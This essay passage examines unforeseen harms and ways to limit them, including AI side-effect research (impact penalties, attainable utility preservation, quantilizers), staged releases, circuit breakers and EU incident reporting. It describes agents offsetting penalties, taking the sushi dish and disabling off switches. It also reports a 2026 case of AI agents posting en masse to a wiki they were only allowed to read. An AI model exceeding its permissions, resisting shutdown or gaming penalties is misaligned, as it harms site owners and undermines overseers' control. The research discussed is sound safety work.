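A faster optimiser does far more damage over the same delay before discovery. Halving the delay cuts the damage by half if the harm is constant, but by about 97% if the harm doubles every year.

Fast harm may be easier to notice, but it can do more damage while people respond. Suppose a harm starts at 1 unit a year, and people detect it when it reaches 8 units a year and then take five years to stop it. If it doubles every ten years, it takes 30 years to reach that level and does about 101 units of damage before it is detected. If it doubles every year, it gets there in three years and does only about 10. But during the five-year response, the slow harm adds about 48 more units, and the fast one adds about 358. Better monitoring would therefore help most with the slow harm, and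 a quicker response would help most with the fast one. The flash crash was obvious within minutes, and an exchange mechanism limited it by automatically pausing trading.

### Can the data warn of a collapse?

Some researchers have looked for signs of an approaching threshold in data that people already collect. Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed the idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009). Near many kinds of threshold, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which is called *critical slowing down*. The effects of successive disturbances then overlap, so the measurements vary more widely and each one resembles the previous one more closely.

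The lake model, in which phosphorus from farms can turn clear water murky, shows what to expect. Its clear state disappears when the inflow reaches about 0.074. For small random disturbances of constant strength, the effect looks like this:

| Inflow | Time for a small disturbance to halve, in the model's units | Variance, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.04 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
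| 0.06 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.07 | 7.2 | 5.0 |

Most of the increase in variance comes near the threshold. At an inflow of 0.06, about four-fifths of the way there, the variance has little more than doubled, and a few years of noisy data might not show the increase.

The signal has appeared in at least one real lake. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues (2011) gradually added largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan to change its food web and compared it with a nearby lake they left alone. They found warning signals more than a year before the change was complete. But they knew which change to expect and measured the lake intensively.

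Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings objected in 2012 that common indicators of an approaching transition, such as variance, can miss real transitions and give false alarms, especially when the record is short. False alarms matter more when collapses are rare. If 20 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a threshold, and a test catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it will flag 16 lakes that are in danger and 98 that are safe, so only 14% of its warnings will be right.

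Boettiger and Hastings also object that many studies test the method by searching for a signal in the records of systems already known to have collapsed. They simulated systems that flipped purely by chance, without moving closer to a threshold. When they selected only the runs that had flipped, the records often showed what looked like a warning. Finding signals before past collapses therefore does not establish that a signal today means a collapse is coming. A fairer test would also include systems that did not collapse, as Carpenter did on a small scale with a comparison lake.

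Even a reliable indicator would apply only to some harms. If damage grows gradually with the pressure, the system has no threshold and so won't slow down as it would near one. A sudden shock can push a system over a threshold before any trend appears. The indicator also works only if somebody measures the right variable often enough.

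## Can an AI system avoid harms that it does not model?

Nobody can write a rule against a harm they have not thought of, and by the time they discover it, the damage may be permanent. AI researchers have therefore looked for ways to make an agent cautious in general, without listing the harms it should avoid. Most of this work concerns *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can.

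One approach is to subtract an *impact penalty* from the reward, in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward at each step as

r − β × d(s; s′).

Here r is the task reward, s is the state the agent has brought about, and s′ is the *baseline*, the state the designer compares s with. The function d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets how much that deviation counts.

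Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for making an omelette and a penalty of 0.3 for breaking the eggs. It still makes the omelette. If the penalty for breaking a vase is also 0.3, and the time lost by walking round the vase reduces the reward by only 0.1, the robot walks round it. A flat ban on irreversible changes would also protect the vase, but it would prevent the robot from ever cooking.

### What to compare the world with

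The obvious baseline, the state of the world when the agent started, penalises the agent even for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a simulated restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Nobody can undo the meal, so an agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, and agents with this baseline did so in the experiments.

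The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But this baseline causes a different problem when the agent's task is to rescue a vase from the end of a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent receives a penalty for as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward for the rescue and then puts the vase back on the belt, which researchers call *offsetting*.

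*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. An agent that rescues a vase from a conveyor belt is penalised only once for the rescue and gains nothing by putting the vase back. However, this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks two steps later, the breakage is not penalised, because by then the vase would break even if the agent did nothing. The usual remedy is for the agent to simulate doing nothing further, from both the state it has caused and the baseline state, and compare the two futures. This works only if the simulation predicts that the vase will break.

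### Counting the states that an action rules out

A simple way to measure deviation is to check whether the agent could still get back to the baseline. In one of the test grids, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it will be stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route and push it to one side. Either push makes the exact starting state unreachable, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box. Both options therefore receive the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route and leaves the box stuck in the corner.

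Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* to tell such cases apart. Let R(s; z) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state z, from 0 if it never can to 1 if it is already there. More precisely, R is the highest expected value of γᴺ that any strategy achieves, where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. The deviation is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the set S:

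d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ_z max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0).

Pushing the box into the corner makes every state in which the box is somewhere else unreachable, so it now carries a larger penalty than pushing the box aside.

The measure also penalises breaking many vases more than breaking one, but the added penalty shrinks quickly with each vase. Suppose a room has ten vases, the agent can break any of them but mend none, and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase rules out every state in which it is intact, which is half of all states, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second raises the penalty to 0.75, and breaking the tenth adds only about 0.001. A robot that has already broken several vases would have little reason to spare the rest. The added penalty shrinks because the formula gives every state equal weight, whether or not anyone cares about it.

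### Preserving the ability to do other things

Designers often correct an objective after they see it go wrong, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's scheme for updating a proxy. The correction comes too late if the agent has already destroyed something that the right objective requires. Turner and colleagues therefore proposed *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), which penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

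The designer gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals in addition to its task. For auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn, with later rewards discounted, if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The penalty and the reward are

PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

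R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s),

where R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight of the penalty.

Suppose a robot has to cross a room, and its auxiliary goals are to water the plants, stack some boxes and put flowers in a vase. Each is worth 10 if it does nothing. The direct route earns 1.0 but breaks the vase, which cuts the third goal to 0. A detour earns 0.9 and leaves the robot slightly further from the boxes, which cuts the second goal to 9.5. With λ = 1, the scores are:

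| Route | Task reward | Score with all three goals | Score without the flower goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 − 10/30 = 0.67 | 1.0 − 0/20 = 1.00 |
| Detour | 0.9 | 0.9 − 0.5/30 = 0.88 | 0.9 − 0.5/20 = 0.875 |

Nobody told the robot that vases matter, but with three goals it takes the detour because one of them, the flower goal, depends on the vase. Without the flower goal, the penalty for breaking the vase is zero and the robot takes the direct route. The penalty does not cover any harm that leaves the auxiliary goals unaffected.

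Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, relying on different goals having similar requirements. Spilt paint, for example, gets in the way of many things a factory robot might later have to do. In one of their tests, five random goals were enough to prevent the side effect. This is some evidence that random goals can prevent damage that narrows the agent's own options, but a robot can ruin a fishery without losing any ability it would use for other tasks.

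The penalty applies to gains in the agent's ability to pursue goals as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would not discourage an agent from disabling its off switch, because doing so leaves it better able to pursue nearly every goal than if people had switched it off. But penalising gains also penalises the agent for a useful discovery that would increase its abilities.

### From small grids to SafeLife

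The 2019 experiments used five tiny grids. On each, the agent could do its job with or without causing a particular side effect, such as wedging a crate in a corner or bumping into a person. The simplest version of AUP, which learned by trial and error without simulating the future, failed the off-switch test.

Turner and colleagues explain this failure with a simplified case. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 point for every step it stays switched on, and γ is 0.996. Staying on forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250 points. The agent has two steps to disable the switch. If it waits one step, it can still disable the switch on the next, so waiting is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. Simulating several steps of inaction restores the large penalty.

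Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) provided a harder test. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can therefore spread a long way. An agent moves through the grid, creates and destroys cells, and earns reward for tasks such as building patterns in marked areas. The levels also contain green patterns that have no effect on its reward.

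*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each run with those that would have been there if the agent had not interfered. The agents never saw this score. SafeLife has billions of states, so completely random auxiliary goals would have been too hard to learn, and they instead used a single goal that the software generated. The agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps while a neural network learned to compress each view of the grid into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this, and in most of the tests it trained on the task with the penalty for another 3.9 million.

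| Task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those with no penalty | Reward with AUP, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

These figures come from levels the agents had trained on. Turner and colleagues also ran one task with a new level every time, and some versions of AUP still reduced side effects without losing reward.

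They also tested a cruder penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. On two of the three tasks where nothing changed by itself, this penalty protected the green cells better than AUP did, though the agent earned less reward. On the task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

SafeLife is good evidence that an agent can avoid damaging things nobody told it to protect. But the agent could observe the green cells, and the network that produced the auxiliary goal had learned from views that contained them, so the experiment did not test harm to something the agent could not observe.

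### Objections to impact penalties

Doing nothing is usually a safe alternative to sending an email for an office agent like those in SABench, but it probably means a crash for an agent driving a car on a motorway. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) argue that a baseline should represent a safe policy, and that designing one for tasks that need continuous control is an open problem. In later work, Krakovna and colleagues instead want the baseline to represent what happens by default, good or bad, because harm that the agent did not cause is not a side effect of its actions. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it would penalise the driving agent for every manoeuvre that prevented a crash.

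Delayed effects are a problem even when the agent simulates the future. Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once it is outside, the default is that the door stays open, so the agent has no reason to go back and close it. A baseline that starts from the beginning of the task gives it a reason to close the door, but also brings back the problem of the agent that returns a rescued vase to the belt. Lindner and colleagues conclude that no existing baseline allows good offsetting, such as closing the door, while preventing bad offsetting, such as returning the vase to the belt.

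Other people complicate the baseline further. An inaction baseline stops the agent from taking the sushi only if the agent correctly predicts that the customer would have eaten it. In a busy office, the agent would have to predict what everyone else would have done if it had stayed idle.

In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes a great deal. A robot that crosses a street may alter next month's weather, and a penalty on change counts harmless effects like this along with real damage. Suppose a robot's score is its reward minus λ times the deviation it causes, and doing nothing scores 0. A safe route earns a reward of 0.9 and has a deviation of 0.50, nearly all of it harmless, while a damaging shortcut earns 1.0 and has a deviation of 0.55. The robot takes the shortcut if λ is below about 1.82 and does nothing if λ is higher, so no value of λ makes it take the safe route. Lindner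 and colleagues suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over all the other disturbances in the world, instead of comparing individual futures.

The size of a change is also a poor guide to its harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. The controller would choose a reaction that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. To correct this, somebody has to tell the controller which kinds of waste matter, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary.

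### Rewarding the agent for what it could do next

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a penalty from a simple reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. When the current task ends, the agent receives a bonus of

β × Σᵢ F(i) × E[γ^Nᵢ],

where F(i) is the probability that future task i comes next, Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and E denotes the expected value. If the agent has broken the vase, Nᵢ is infinite for any task that involves putting flowers in it, and that part of the bonus is zero.

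On its own, this bonus encourages the agent to take the sushi, because a future task might involve sushi. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing, and replace Nᵢ with the larger of the two agents' step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the imaginary agent can never complete a task that needs it, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. With this change, the agent has the same incentives in a deterministic world as under relative reachability.

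The method was tested on small grids. The Sushi column gives the average number of times per run that the agent interfered with the dish, and the other columns give the average number of side effects.

| Bonus | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
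| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, approximated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes. The approximation avoided about two-thirds of the side effects on that grid. Any realistic environment would need an approximation, so the approximation's results are the better guide to performance in practice.

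The method measures from the start of the task, so an agent could again have a reason to undo its own work. Krakovna and colleagues would prevent this by continuing to reward the agent for the completed task. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear end, and that an agent that keeps earning rewards has a reason to avoid being switched off.

More recently, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the AUP penalty to language-model agents.

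### Learning from people who notice the harm

An agent can also ask people what to avoid. Saisubramanian and colleagues have the agent learn a separate penalty for side effects from human feedback, then minimise those side effects while staying close to its best performance on the task. This works well for the chemical plant, because a person can point out that one waste product is poisonous and another is not. In a different scheme, the agent asks an overseer which features of its environment it may change, and chooses the most informative questions. Lindner and colleagues suggest combining feedback with an impact penalty, so that the agent asks when it predicts a large impact.

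People can also change the environment instead of retraining the agent, as Saisubramanian and colleagues recommend in some cases. For example, someone might put a protective sheet over a rug before a robot pushes a dirty box across it. This is often cheaper than changing the software, and it works even if nobody can alter the robot's objective.

Both remedies depend on somebody recognising the harm. A farmer in the 1990s who had to approve every injection of diclofenac would have approved them all, because the cattle recovered and nobody had yet connected the drug with vulture deaths. Rare harms are also easy to miss. If one action in 1,000 does damage and an overseer reviews 200 actions, the chance that the overseer sees no damage is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) think it is unclear how well an agent can learn from oversight to avoid side effects, and expect the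 answer to depend on how varied the training situations are.

Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) found a way for an agent to infer human preferences that nobody has stated. If a vase is intact in a room full of people, those people have probably been taking care not to break it, so the agent can infer that it should do the same. The method works best for things that people have deliberately arranged or protected. It would have revealed little about India's vultures, which survived for centuries without anyone trying to keep them alive.

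### Choosing at random from the better options

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the *quantilizer*, an idea from its researcher Jessica Taylor, in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer does not try to measure impact. It starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the choices competent people would make. It ranks the actions by its objective, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how likely each action was in the trusted distribution.

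Suppose an AI system has to choose a release schedule for a dam. Human operators have drawn up 1,000 schedules, all equally trusted, one of which would destroy the fishery. Nobody knows that this danger exists. If that schedule produces the most electricity, a system that maximises output will choose it. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks at random from the 100 most productive schedules, so its chance of destroying the fishery is at most 1 in 100.

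The general argument is short. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer picks a with probability at most D(a)/q, because it discards the lower-ranked actions and scales up the rest by a factor of 1/q. If c(a) is the harm that a does, and harm is never negative, then

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ Σₐ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

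If the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. The argument does not depend on what c is, so it covers harms that the system does not represent and the designers have never imagined.

A smaller q improves performance but weakens the bound. For illustration, suppose the schedules' outputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10:

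| Fraction q | Average output | Upper limit on the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the operators) | 100 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 108 | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 118 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 127 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 134 | 100% |

In this example, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 18 units of output and raises the limit on risk tenfold. The next tenfold increase in the limit adds only 9 units, and the one after that adds 7. Mild optimisation therefore achieves much of the gain with a small part of the possible risk.

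*When to use quantilization* explains that no strategy offers a better guarantee than quantilization when any action could be the harmful one. An agent that strongly favours one action is at risk if that action causes the hidden harm. An agent that maximises a weighted mixture of its objective and similarity to human choices usually also settles on a single action, so it has the same weakness.

A quantilizer's safety depends on its trusted distribution. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing with picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, but also raises the question of where trusted distributions come from. If dam operators have always suppressed the seasonal flood, the expected harm under a distribution based on their choices is already high, so the bound does not help. People routinely used diclofenac on cattle and planted pure spruce, so a quantilizer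 based on their choices would have done the same.

Risk also accumulates over repeated choices. If a quantilizer makes 100 independent choices, each with a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. The risk grows even more, relative to the operators' own, when a disaster requires several particular steps. If it requires three, and the operators would choose each with a probability of 0.05, they would take all three about once in 8,000 attempts. A quantilizer that applies q = 0.1 separately at every step could choose each with a probability of 0.5, and so take all three once in eight attempts. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to policies for a whole series of decisions. The limit of 1/q then applies to the series as a whole, but the system can depart much less from human behaviour at each step.

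*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) points out that the guarantee fails if actions can also have unlimited hidden benefits. Suppose half of the human choices do 100 units of unmeasured good and the other half do 100 units of unmeasured harm. The average is zero, so the distribution looks safe, but the top tenth might consist entirely of harmful choices. Only copying the whole distribution is then certain to preserve the average.

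Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple control tasks with faulty objectives. In one, a simulated hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to travel. Quantilizers did better than ordinary reinforcement learning on all three tasks. Compared with imitating the human demonstrations, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including the only one for which the theory offered a guarantee. Carey overstates these results by writing in the abstract that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

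Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests that limiting the strength of optimisation is unlikely to be worthwhile, because it reduces performance generally. It describes short-sighted training, in which developers ignore outcomes beyond a limited time, as a way to discourage elaborate exploitative plans without reducing short-term performance. But this training gives an agent no reason to avoid a harm that takes two years to appear.

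### When nobody has represented the harm

These methods need different kinds of knowledge. With an impact penalty, the agent must be able to predict or observe a change that the penalty counts, but nobody has to name the harm. Feedback and reshaping the environment require a person who knows about the harm. A quantilizer needs neither kind of knowledge, but somebody has to supply a distribution of actions that is already fairly safe.

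Suppose an AI system had to choose the turbine coating in the earlier dam example, where one coating poisons fish and nobody knows it. An AUP agent might have catching fish downstream as an auxiliary goal. But if its model contains no link between coatings and fish, it will predict the same catch for every coating, so the penalty will be zero. An agent that learned from experience could discover the link without understanding the chemistry, but only if its training included poisoned rivers and a count of the fish. An overseer who does not know about the poison would approve the choice.

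A quantilizer would give some protection if the coating is unusual. If one engineer in 1,000 would choose it, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses it at most 1% of the time, however cheap or durable it is. But if most engineers use the coating, the quantilizer will probably use it too.

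## What can people do when they cannot map the dependencies?

A dam operator who unknowingly buys a poisonous turbine coating can still limit the damage by coating one turbine first, paying someone to count the fish, and keeping the old blades. The operator can take these precautions without suspecting the coating. They all cost money, mostly in years when nothing goes wrong, so the operator needs a way to decide how much to spend on them.

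### The value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wilderness that an owner could develop now or later. Development is irreversible, but an owner who waits keeps both options and may learn what the wilderness is worth. Waiting therefore has extra value, even for an owner who does not mind risk. The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the delay gives the owner time to learn something new.

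Suppose an irreversible act yields 10 but has a 5% chance of a hidden harm of 100. Acting at once is worth 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 5. A trial costs 1 and, if the harm exists, reveals it with probability d, in which case nobody goes ahead. The value of running the trial first is

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (1 − d) × (10 − 100) − 1 = 4 + 4.5d.

| Chance that the trial reveals the harm, d | Value of running the trial first | Chance of harm after a clean trial |
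|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.6 | 1.0% |
| 22% | 5.0 | 3.9% |
| 5% | 4.2 | 4.8% |

If the trial has an 80% chance of catching the harm (d = 80%), it is clearly worthwhile. If the harm develops slowly and the trial has only a 5% chance of catching it, the trial is worse than acting at once. A clean result then lowers the estimated risk only from 5% to 4.8%, though it may reassure people much more than that. A six-month trial of a drug whose effects take ten years to recognise is an example.

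When a harm is slow to appear, it is better to look for an earlier sign, such as the number of young fish on the floodplain, than to wait for the adult catch two years later. People can also make the act itself reversible, so that they can keep learning after they start. Suppose a redesign lets them stop once the harm appears, leaving damage of 20 and no benefit. Going ahead without a trial is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5, so the redesign is worth up to 3.5.

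In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) separates the value of learning while waiting from the net gain from waiting. In the first row of the table, learning is worth 3.6 and waiting loses 1, so the net gain is 2.6. If waiting lost 4, acting at once would be better, even though the trial would be just as informative.

### Staged release

In a staged release, a few people receive something new first, and the rest receive it only if nothing goes wrong. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers all at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had crashed, and many needed manual repair. If CrowdStrike had started with 1% of those machines and waited, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since adopted staged releases.

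A plan for undoing a change has to cover its effects as well as the change itself. CrowdStrike could withdraw the update, but this did not undo its effects. India could ban diclofenac with one decision, but vultures have been very slow to return because a pair raises at most one chick a year.

Small stages also miss rare harms, as human overseers do. If a fault affects one user in 10,000, a test group needs about 30,000 users to have a 95% chance of including at least one case. Some harms appear only at full scale. The algorithm that sold 75,000 futures contracts in the flash crash would probably have passed a test with 750, because the market could easily have absorbed them. And each stage has to last long enough for the harm to show, which delays the benefit for everyone still waiting.

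### Monitoring by people with no stake

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who checked their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some plants instead received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The share of plants that auditors wrongly reported as meeting the standard fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.

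That is strong evidence that people report measurements more honestly when they are independent. But the auditors were measuring pollutants on a list, and finding an effect that nobody has listed requires someone who is free to choose what to look at.

In 2026, outsiders with that freedom exposed unexpected behaviour by AI agents. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reports that between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as their own noticeboard. Four security researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* reports that the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it. A test of whether the agents completed their tasks would not have covered their edits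 to a dormant wiki.

The researchers may not have been the first to notice, however. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before the company commented publicly. If so, the outsiders' advantage was that they had less reason to keep quiet. But according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that Hugging Face noticed the July attack first.

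Open-ended monitoring is expensive, because people who check many things raise many false alarms and somebody has to investigate each one.

### Buffers, modules and automatic halts

Other defences work without anyone finding the fault. A buffer, such as spare water or cash, gives people time to respond, provided somebody watches how much is left. Another defence is modularity, which means dividing a system into groups with few links between them. Luis Gilarranz and colleagues (2017) tested it with springtails, tiny soil animals, living in linked containers. When they disturbed one population, the damage stayed largely within its module. In their accompanying model, modularity reduced the total population when nothing went wrong, but its benefits offset that reduction when there was even a small local disturbance.

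An automatic halt stops a process when some quantity leaves its normal range, whatever the reason. Stock exchanges use halts called *circuit breakers*. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in one day, unless the fall happens late in the trading session.

Traders know where that threshold is, so anyone who may need to sell today has a reason to sell before a halt makes it impossible. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares a model market with a circuit breaker to one without. With the breaker, volatility and trading rise sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the *magnet effect*. The paper's data support the model's predictions.

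China's experience was worse. Under a rule introduced in January 2016, a 5% fall in its main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both thresholds on 4 January and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. The regulator then suspended the rule. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still held shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

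*The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a related effect in individual shares, which also had daily price limits. On one measure, the pull of a share's upper limit was six times as strong when the market index came within about 3% of a halt. That result comes from a small group of shares that were rising while the market collapsed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

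Halts can still be useful. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes an earlier summary of Chen and colleagues' work, in which a halt can leave investors better or worse off overall, depending on how much they trade to share risk and how much out of irrational speculation. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* offers a theoretical argument for triggering halts by volatility instead of at a set price, because this weakens the magnet effect. The trigger for the five-second pause that ended the fall in E-mini futures in 2010 depended on the orders waiting at that moment, so traders had no fixed price to race towards.

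### Treating an intervention as an experiment

*Adaptive management*, which the ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed in the 1970s and 1980s, assumes that the manager's model is wrong somewhere. Managers write down their predictions, vary their actions enough to test them, leave some places alone for comparison, and change the policy when the results differ from their predictions.

In March 1996, managers of Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River released a week-long artificial flood to rebuild sandbars in the Grand Canyon. They had assumed that sand built up on the riverbed over several years, where a flood could lift it. The flood did rebuild sandbars, but much of the sand came from the lower parts of existing bars, so repeated floods could have used them up. Since 2012 the managers have timed such floods to follow storms that wash new sand into the river. Each flood sends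 some water around the turbines, which reduces the electricity the dam generates.

Such successes are rare. Walters (2007) reviewed about 100 attempts at adaptive management and judged most of them failures because nobody carried out the planned experiment. He blamed a lack of money for monitoring, officials who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the work. Westgate and colleagues (2013) found 1,336 articles on adaptive management in the literature on managing ecosystems, but only 61 claimed to put it into practice. Those 61 described 54 projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data to support them.

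Adaptive management may be a sound method, but an official who proposes it has to tell the public that the policy might be wrong and that it will deliberately leave out some places. Planners who depend on adaptive management should therefore secure the money for monitoring, and agree which results would stop the intervention, before they begin.

### The case against general caution

The economist Albert Hirschman distrusted people who cite unexpected harm as a reason to do nothing. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), he described how, over two centuries, opponents of the French Revolution, wider voting rights and the welfare state all claimed that attempts to improve society make matters worse. He accepted that such attempts sometimes backfire but did not accept that they usually do. Unforeseen effects can be welcome, as when compulsory schooling made it easier for mothers to take paid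 work, and harmful ones often cancel only part of the benefit. The low failure rate of screened weed biocontrol supports his view.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that a strong precautionary principle, which forbids any step that might do serious harm, gives no guidance because precautions can do serious harm too. Longer drug trials prevent some side effects, but patients may die while they wait. In a larger example, Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity became more expensive. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in a 2019 working paper that people heated their homes less as a result, and that this caused at least 1,280 extra deaths by 2014.

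Both objections defeat a rule that always favours inaction, but they do not show that people should treat every risk alike. People can use what they learn from a reversible mistake to correct it, but after an irreversible one the knowledge may come too late to help. Scale matters for a similar reason. If only one district tries a new cattle drug, vultures from neighbouring districts can recolonise it, and people can compare vulture death rates between the districts. Neither is possible if the whole country adopts the drug at once. Sunstein himself later supported extra precaution against irreversible and catastrophic harm.

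Delay can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies waiting. The OECD notes that the costs of a policy may also be impossible to recover, as when people invest in equipment that has only one use. A fair comparison of acting and waiting has to include what people could undo after each.

### What the rules for AI require

Rules on reporting AI incidents are new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet introduced such reporting widely. The EU's AI Act now requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 2 August 2026 as the start date of the Commission's power to enforce this requirement.

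Providers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. A provider has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, even if that is years after the incident.

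The event also has to count as a serious incident, and DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of one vague or undefined. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the DseWiki episode met the definition, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure stopped. OpenAI reported it anyway. Under the code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to report such cases.

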